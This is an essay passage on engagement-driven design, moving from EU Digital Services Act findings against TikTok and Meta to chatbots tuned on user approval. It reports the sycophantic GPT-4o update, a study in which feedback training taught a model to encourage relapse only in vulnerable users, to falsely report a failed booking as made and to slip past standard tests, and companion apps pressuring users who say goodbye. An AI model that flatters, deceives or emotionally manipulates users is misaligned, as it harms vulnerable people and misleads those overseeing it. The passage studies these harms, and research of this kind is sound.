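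The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35). A platform can break the law by assessing a risk badly, so European regulators do not have to prove that a particular user, like Kaley, came to harm.

The Commission has applied these duties to addictive design in two cases. In preliminary findings published on 6 February 2026, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's tools for limiting screen time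 too easy to dismiss.

On 10 July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), calls for Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The announcement says these features put the brain on "autopilot", but does not estimate how much longer any of them keeps people scrolling. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the July findings contestable. The act does not list forbidden features, so the legal basis depends largely on how far a general duty to reduce risks allows the Commission to dictate a design.

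A third set of findings, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's recommender system itself. A senior EU official quoted in The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* acknowledged that the target was the company's engagement-based business model. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The alleged harm comes mainly from repetition, whereas the YouTube debate was about whether viewers moved on to more extreme videos.

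According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' express requests to see less of something. Suppose pressing "not interested" takes five points off a topic and watching a clip on it to the end adds one. If a girl presses the button on a dieting video, then watches five more to the end because they upset her and she cannot look away, the topic returns to its original score. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want and test the algorithm regularly.

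If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos, it would know much less about what many people enjoy, because they watch without liking or commenting on anything. A feed built on likes would also encourage creators to beg for likes. A company could test less drastic changes first, such as ignoring viewing time only for videos about dieting or self-harm, or letting one press of "not interested" outweigh any amount of watching.

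TikTok rejects both sets of findings. It told Gizmodo that the February ones were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November it said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements about its platform, as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports.

These findings are preliminary. Each company can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it rules. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, 6% of 2024 advertising revenue alone would be nearly $10 billion. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

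## Chatbots trained and tuned on user approval

Chatbot companies already collect the kind of explicit feedback that the European Commission wants TikTok to rely on. ChatGPT users, for example, can give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. But explicit ratings can also mislead, because people may approve of a reply that flatters them.

### Where users' reactions enter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a language model into ChatGPT. Staff first train the model to imitate good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, much as X sets the weights in its feed formula.

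Developers have usually paid people to rate chatbots' replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes growing interest in training on customers' own ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Unlike paid raters, customers may also have just told the chatbot about something personal, such as a divorce.

OpenAI uses people's reactions again before it releases a new version. It gives the version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they use the product. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure.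 A spokesperson said that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but people can also return out of habit.

ChatGPT's memory feature carries information from one conversation into the next. This doesn't retrain the model, but it gives the model more information to use when tailoring its replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, in April 2025 a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential.

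OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used by default. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while the new ratings signal favours the flattering reply by 0.25 and the change to memory favours it by 0.2. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but with both changes the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher.

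None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and their results were generally good. Users in the A/B test liked the new version and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, thought it felt slightly off. The company followed the users' preference and later called that decision "the wrong call".

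The launch finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It explained that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

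The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test, because it involved ordinary customers, about 500 million a week, and a company has little reason to invent a failure of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings signal, because OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem and published no comparison of the model with and without that signal.

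Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot was the cause. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have been ill anyway, so the estimate doesn't establish this either.

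In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some customers said they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

OpenAI's update flattered everyone, so people noticed within hours. Using only simulated users, Williams and colleagues studied whether training on ratings could produce a model that treats most people well but manipulates a few, which would be harder to notice.

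The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. It talked to simulated users, other language models gave its replies something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings. They repeated this several times in four settings.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as going back to drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a third, which involved political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. The fourth is closest to the ten-round example because the model's advice affected its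 later ratings. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who would do so. They gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage relapse in these users and gave everyone else sound advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

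A simple calculation shows why training leads to this result. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the other 2%, who are vulnerable, do the reverse.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 88.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 90.0% |

The third policy beats the second by only 1.6 percentage points, but training that maximises approval will still favour it if the model can identify the vulnerable users. A test of the finished model on a hundred typical users would find about two who got harmful replies.

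Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the retrained model scored the same as the original. The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter didn't catch.

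The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. The model had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, but the same behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion. The researchers could not get training over longer conversations to work reliably, so they left open whether a model would learn slower forms of influence.

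### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how the apps respond to these goodbyes.

For the audit, the researchers tested six real apps with simulated users. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o wrote four messages to a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. The reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

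In the experiment, 1,161 paid American participants each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
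| Wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the second reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that participants sent after all five manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40% they were simply being polite. One participant responded to Jessie's pleas with "You take care of yourself too".

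Engagement here is a poor sign of satisfaction, since the people who wrote more were often trying to leave. But the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the manipulation, because the peaceful-day reply closes the conversation while "one more thing" invites an answer. An innocent question such as "Same time tomorrow?" would also invite an answer, but the experiment didn't include one. It also measured only a single farewell, so it can't show whether such tactics keep customers for longer. In a later experiment with paid participants, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

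The audit doesn't show what caused these replies. A company might have instructed its model to give them, or trained it for longer conversations until they emerged. The model might also have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction. The audit found no such replies from Flourish, which suggests that a company can avoid them if it wants to.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

People may talk to a companion chatbot for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of different levels of chatbot warmth over a month.

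A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the model's own to make its replies friendlier and more personal, or subtract to make them colder. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths from −1 to +1. At +1, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user as a friend would. They estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale.

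The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions were never more helpful than the cold ones. A company that tuned its chatbot on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot later.

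Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Those with warm versions scored 6 points higher over the month, and their sadness also rose faster, even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as liking a thing less while wanting it more, a pattern researchers also find in some addictions. Participants liked moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them, while the warmest version put some people off.

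Sadness increased mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and it increased with the cold versions too. Some of it may be regret at the end of a daily routine. After four weeks, the researchers found no benefit to participants' psychological or social health. Any loss from the warm chatbots was therefore that people became attached without benefiting, at least over a month and among recruited volunteers.

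### Flattery, loneliness and other people

Warmth and sycophancy are different, since a warm friend can still say that a plan is a bad idea. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with its users and kept its tone the same. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

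Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people. They also became nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The researchers suggest that feeling easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and they did not directly manipulate how understood people felt.

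In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was objective. A company that let customers choose between chatbots would thus end up with a good deal of sycophancy, even if it never trained on their ratings.

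Sycophantic advice may also affect the quarrel a person asks about. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants who got such advice were less willing to repair a conflict, yet trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person less often. Ibrahim's team tested for a related effect in 1,099 people, but one conversation with their sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Both results can be right, because someone can see the other side and still feel no need to apologise.

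Evidence on how AI companions affect loneliness is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites an experiment in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, and other research in which lonely people who kept using one grew more distant from their friends. The paper calls this a paradox. A randomised trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 participants to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

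This trial was small enough to miss modest effects. With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim's team found.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers could not assign people to be heavy users, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The same doubt applies to the claim in the subtitle of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less contact with people.

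### Persuasion by volume

A sycophantic chatbot supports the opinions a user already holds. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with one made people's political views more extreme. A persuasive chatbot argues for a position whether or not the user agrees with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 online survey participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

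Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved these ratings by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. The gap remained when the same AI coached the debaters. But when the researchers slowed the AI down, limiting it to messages of about 50 words with a minute and a half between them, it did no better than the coached debaters.

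The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when limited. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

The team also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

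Most of the effect of a single conversation faded. At follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The effect might build up in someone who talks politics with a chatbot every week, but the study did not test repeated conversations.

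The participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. A company's ordinary chatbot may not try to persuade people, and a warning may help if it does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded after learning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, although nearly all its claims were accurate.

### Chatbot words in human speech

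Chatbots can influence how people talk without changing their opinions. ChatGPT uses some English words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often than people do. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development looked for such words in podcasts and in recordings of academic talks on YouTube. Speakers used the words more often after ChatGPT's release, and the increase was larger than the words' earlier trends and the use of similar words would suggest.

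The researchers didn't recruit the speakers, who were giving academic talks or appearing on podcasts, and didn't know which of them used ChatGPT. Some may have read from scripts that it helped write, but the words also became more common in unscripted podcasts, which suggests that people had absorbed them too. They could have picked them up from a chatbot or, through norm learning, from each other.

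### Advertising, laws and lawsuits

A subscriber pays a chatbot company the same amount whether she chats for one hour or ten, and each reply costs the company money. With advertising, longer conversations can bring in more revenue because they leave room for more ads. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads when De Freitas's team audited them. Of the five commercial apps in the audit, PolyBuzz and Talkie most often responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, and Chai did so least often, so ads alone do not explain the difference.

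OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It said that the ads would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Meta earns money from chats less directly, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram.

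American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to tell users that they are talking to software and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In California, companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and people harmed by a violation can sue. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that clause, so the law mostly regulates what companies disclose and how they handle crises. Companies can still train chatbots on engagement.

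Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several cases brought by other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

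By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, say ChatGPT discouraged their son from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and gave him instructions for suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him many times to seek help. These are allegations, and like Kaley's case against Meta, each concerns what happened to one person.

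Section 230 may protect chatbot companies less than it protects platforms, because it covers material provided by somebody else, whereas a chatbot composes its own replies. If so, a plaintiff who blames a reply would not need to separate the product's design from its content, as Kaley's lawyers had to, but she would still have to prove that the reply contributed to the harm.

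## What the precedent supports in judging newer AI systems

A lawsuit may establish whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death, but usually only years later. A company about to release a more personal chatbot, or a school deciding whether to allow one, needs some idea of its effects in advance. Many people look to the history of social media for this.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of a campaign group called the Center for Humane Technology, made the comparison famous in 2023 with a talk called "The AI Dilemma". According to the summary by Carrigan (2023) in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, they described social media as the "first contact with AI", in which companies set out to maximise engagement, which sounded harmless but had huge unintended consequences. They described chatbots and image generators as the "second contact", in which software creates material instead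 of selecting it. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) repeated the warning about AI in the *New York Times*, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI by recalling Congress's failure over social media, as Carlton and Neikrie (2023) recount in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*.

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, list five attributes in Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made* that they think made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. For example, many people have learned to scroll past the ads in search results, but they would find it harder to tell whether a chatbot had recommended a toaster because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid.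 An assistant that knows someone's whole life would also be hard to leave, even if none of her friends used it. Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that Americans made the wrong choices about privacy and liability when social media was new, and now face similar choices about AI.

These versions share an argument with four steps:

1. Ranking by engagement changed how people behave and live together.
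2. Neither users nor designers chose those changes on reflection.
3. Newer AI systems share the features that caused the changes.
4. People should therefore expect unforeseen changes from newer AI systems, and test for them.

### How much did feeds change?

Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* accuses Harris and Raskin of treating algorithms as monsters and asserting as fact that they cause all the harm. The complaint has some force, because most experiments on feeds found small or undetectable effects on users' feelings and opinions. But there is good evidence that online platforms changed how people find partners and organise protests, and that likes affect what people post.

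Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, reply that such experiments tend to understate the effects. Many of them have long-time users give something up. Asking experienced Duolingo users to stop for a week would not show whether the app teaches Spanish, because they would still speak it at the end. A short trial can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them.

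Participants' friends also make the algorithm's effect harder to measure. When researchers move someone to a chronological feed, she still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and reshared, which shrinks the difference between her group and the control group.

These arguments show that a null result can hide an effect, but not that there is one. Taken too far, they would mean that no experiment could count against any theory of harm. Bak-Coleman's team accept that experiments can also overstate effects, and they recommend combining methods with different weaknesses. They are less cautious about the experiment on X. They say it illustrates "very well" that an algorithm's effects continue after it is switched off, but the users who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently from the rest.

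There is good evidence that feeds changed some behaviour and opportunities, but the evidence that they caused lasting changes in taste or in hostility between parties is weak. This is enough to justify testing newer AI systems, but not to predict that they will do great damage.

### Radio addicts and other alarms

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared them to alcoholics. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to radio plays instead of using their phones.

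Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this case to introduce a pattern that she also finds with comics, television and video games. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can give useful answers, a newer technology arrives and public concern shifts to that.

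If most past alarms about technology came to nothing, social media may be an exception or another false alarm, and in either case it would be a poor guide to AI. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* makes this kind of charge against Harris and Raskin. It quotes a post by the Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, saying that people should ask how a technology resembles earlier ones as well as how it differs.

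Orben's history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm. This weakens the argument that parents' and teachers' observations show harm even though experiments find small effects. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, for example, cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health, but parents in the 1930s had similar fears about radio.

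But when people stop worrying about a technology, that doesn't show it was safe either. By Orben's account, earlier worries faded because people began to worry about something newer, not because research had settled them. Radio is also an imperfect precedent, because a station broadcast the same programme to everyone, while feeds and chatbots adjust to each user's reactions.

Orben still leaves room for concern about new technologies. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become clear, society has adjusted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive. This is a reason to look for effects early, whether or not the current alarm is justified.

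### Who chose the changes?

People joined Facebook and downloaded Tinder voluntarily, but they chose the long-term and collective effects only in a sense, because they made each choice separately. A woman who follows an account that X suggests doesn't decide what her chronological feed will look like next year, and a student who joins TikTok doesn't choose a campus where everyone else uses it too. Users also differ in whether they want to change their habits. In the 2020 phone experiment, about as many participants wanted to cut down sharply as wanted no change.

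The claim that designers did not choose the changes is hard to reconcile with the lawsuits. Plaintiffs say that Meta knew its apps were hard to stop using, and juries in two states have found against the company. If Meta foresaw some of the harm, calling it an accident understates the company's responsibility. Carrigan similarly objects that Harris and Raskin describe a race between technology companies without discussing the industry's political economy, meaning who owns the technology and how they profit from it.

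Designers can foresee one effect and miss another. Facebook's staff could predict that rewarding comments would bring more of them and still not foresee that a Polish party would write nastier posts. However, the objection does affect how much testing can achieve, because tests that a company can keep secret will not protect users from harm it has decided to tolerate. Meta never published the results of Project Mercury, its experiment on leaving Facebook.

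### Which features carry over to chatbots

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that they share 12, including personalisation, the recording of what users do, and decisions that outsiders cannot inspect. They differ on the other nine. A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, gives a single answer and then waits, whereas social media connects users with each other and supplies posts for as long as they keep scrolling.

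Appel considers these mostly differences of degree for regulation. Predicting how newer AI systems will affect people depends less on how many features they share with recommender systems and social media than on whether those shared features caused the earlier changes.

| Effect found with social media | Feature behind it | Nearest equivalent in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that provoke replies spread | Ranking by predicted reactions | Training and testing on users' approval |
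| People post more outrage | Likes from an audience | Praise from the chatbot, with no audience |
| Readers misjudge what is normal | A few very active people write much of what others read | One model answers millions of people |
| Students use apps they wish nobody had | Their friends are on the same app | Little so far |
| People stay longer than they meant to | A feed with no end | Replies that resist a goodbye, in some companion apps |

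The first row applies best to newer AI systems. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its A/B test because users liked it, so there is direct evidence of that risk. The evidence about likes, norms and collective traps applies less well because it depends on other people being present. *Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) applies lessons from regulating harmful content and addictive design on social media to companion apps, which resemble social media more closely than a chatbot used to check a spreadsheet does.

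Private conversations with a chatbot can have public effects. A thousand newspaper columnists have different blind spots, so their mistakes partly cancel out, but a popular chatbot can give the same slanted answer to everyone who asks. The spread of "delve" in podcasts is a harmless example of how one source can influence many people who never see each other's conversations.

Many chatbot companies rely on subscriptions, so they have less reason than Facebook to prolong a single conversation, but they still need customers to come back. OpenAI was already tracking return visits when it released the sycophantic update, nine months before it announced a test of ads. The flattery did not depend on advertising, though advertising could strengthen the incentive.

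The law may make chatbot companies more careful. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* reports that legal experts largely agree that Section 230 will not shield chatbots as it has shielded platforms. But people use chatbots for things they never did with feeds, such as drafting a will or deciding whether to see a doctor. The history of social media doesn't show how handing over tasks like these affects people's own judgement, so the largest changes could come from features without precedent.

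### Evidence that arrives late

Facebook opened in February 2004. One of the first randomised trials of giving it up, in which Morten Tromholt asked some of 1,095 Danes to stay off it for a week, appeared about 12 years later, in 2016. The first jury verdicts holding Meta responsible for harm to young users came in March 2026, 22 years after Facebook opened.

Researchers have been quicker to study chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 28 months later, in March 2025, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a month-long study of 981 users that randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it. But five months after the study came out, OpenAI replaced the model it had tested, GPT-4o, as ChatGPT's default. Lawsuits have also come sooner, though court decisions have not. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI less than two years after ChatGPT's release, but the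 case settled without a legal finding.

Legal officials sometimes reach conclusions about a technology's harms before scientists agree. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. In 2022 a London coroner attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people at all. A coroner decides how someone died and does not hold a company liable.

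According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias describe a cycle that delays evidence. Companies put little money into safety research, which leaves the work to independent scientists who lack funds and data. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late or never. Governments hesitate to regulate without it, so companies have no reason to pay for more research. Some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety research until they see causal evidence of harm, while also declining to fund the studies that could provide it.

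The two researchers propose public registries where people can report harm, like those for polluted rivers and car crashes. Registries could detect a new problem within weeks, but they can't show how common it is or what caused it. A thousand reports of distress after chatbot use might be many or few, depending on how many users would have been distressed anyway.

They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a threshold at which researchers start to test remedies without waiting for proof of harm. A panel of experts or members of the public would set the threshold, and would lower it for a company that obstructs outside research or hides its own, which gives companies a reason to cooperate. Crossing the threshold would only start a trial of a remedy such as break reminders, so the proposal is milder than the precautionary principle, which requires companies to prove that a product is safe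 and which Orben called "very extreme" in 2020.

*Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, rejects the comparison between social media and AI regulation as a "false equivalency". It argues that nobody could have foreseen today's social media twenty years ago, that people still disagree about what a better version would look like, and that regulating AI too early could be very costly. These are reasonable objections to writing detailed rules now, but much weaker objections to testing AI systems. ITIF itself wants the government to start by identifying specific harms, and testing is one way to find them.

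### Designing the tests

A developer could begin by disclosing what it optimises. In 2023, Twitter (now X) published ranking weights showing that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a list of the signals used to reward it in training, the weight of each signal, and the measures that decide whether a new version launches. If OpenAI had published such a list in April 2025, outsiders could have asked why it included thumbs-up ratings but no test for sycophancy.

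To find lasting effects, researchers need people who have not yet used the product. Taking it away from long-time users can miss effects that persist after they stop, just as people who quit Duolingo still know some of the language they learned. The number of people who have never used a chatbot is shrinking, but researchers can also study new features, which even existing users have not tried. A company that adds memory or a more affectionate voice could release it to a random half of its users first and to the rest later.

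Measuring slow effects requires comparison groups that last. A company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year after a launch, which would show whether early enthusiasm fades while attachment grows, as happened in the four-week trial of warm chatbots. The old version might be worse or less safe, so the company would need to get the group's consent and keep fixing serious faults.

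Studies of effects that pass between people should randomise whole groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite experiments on Reddit communities and on municipalities, as well as the IRL trial, a Cambridge study of teenagers' mental health that also works at group level. They note that technology companies already use such designs to test their own features. For chatbots, a school district could give a homework assistant to half its schools a year before the others, so that pupils without the assistant would mostly have classmates without it too.

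Researchers could also ask people whether they endorse how they have changed. A woman who has used a companion app for a year may say she is happy to see less of her friends, but the app may have influenced that answer. Researchers could ask her at the start how much time she hopes to spend with friends, then show her that answer a year later and ask whether she stands by it or by her current view. They would ask the same questions of people who don't use the app, because people's hopes change without it too. If she prefers her new life after seeing her old answer, that is some evidence in favour of the change, though someone the app had thoroughly manipulated might say the same.

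All of this works better if outsiders can check the results. Appel recommends that companies give researchers lasting access to data, permission to publish and legal protection. Without these, outsiders have to improvise, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they used a browser extension to reorder X's feeds.

For 24 days in November 2024, Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model that played one of 14 invented people. Accounts for the same person followed the same instructions but displayed different ages, genders or locations, so systematic differences in what X showed them came from its response to those details. The details made little difference on average across the 14 people, but they mattered for some of them, in directions that varied from person to person.

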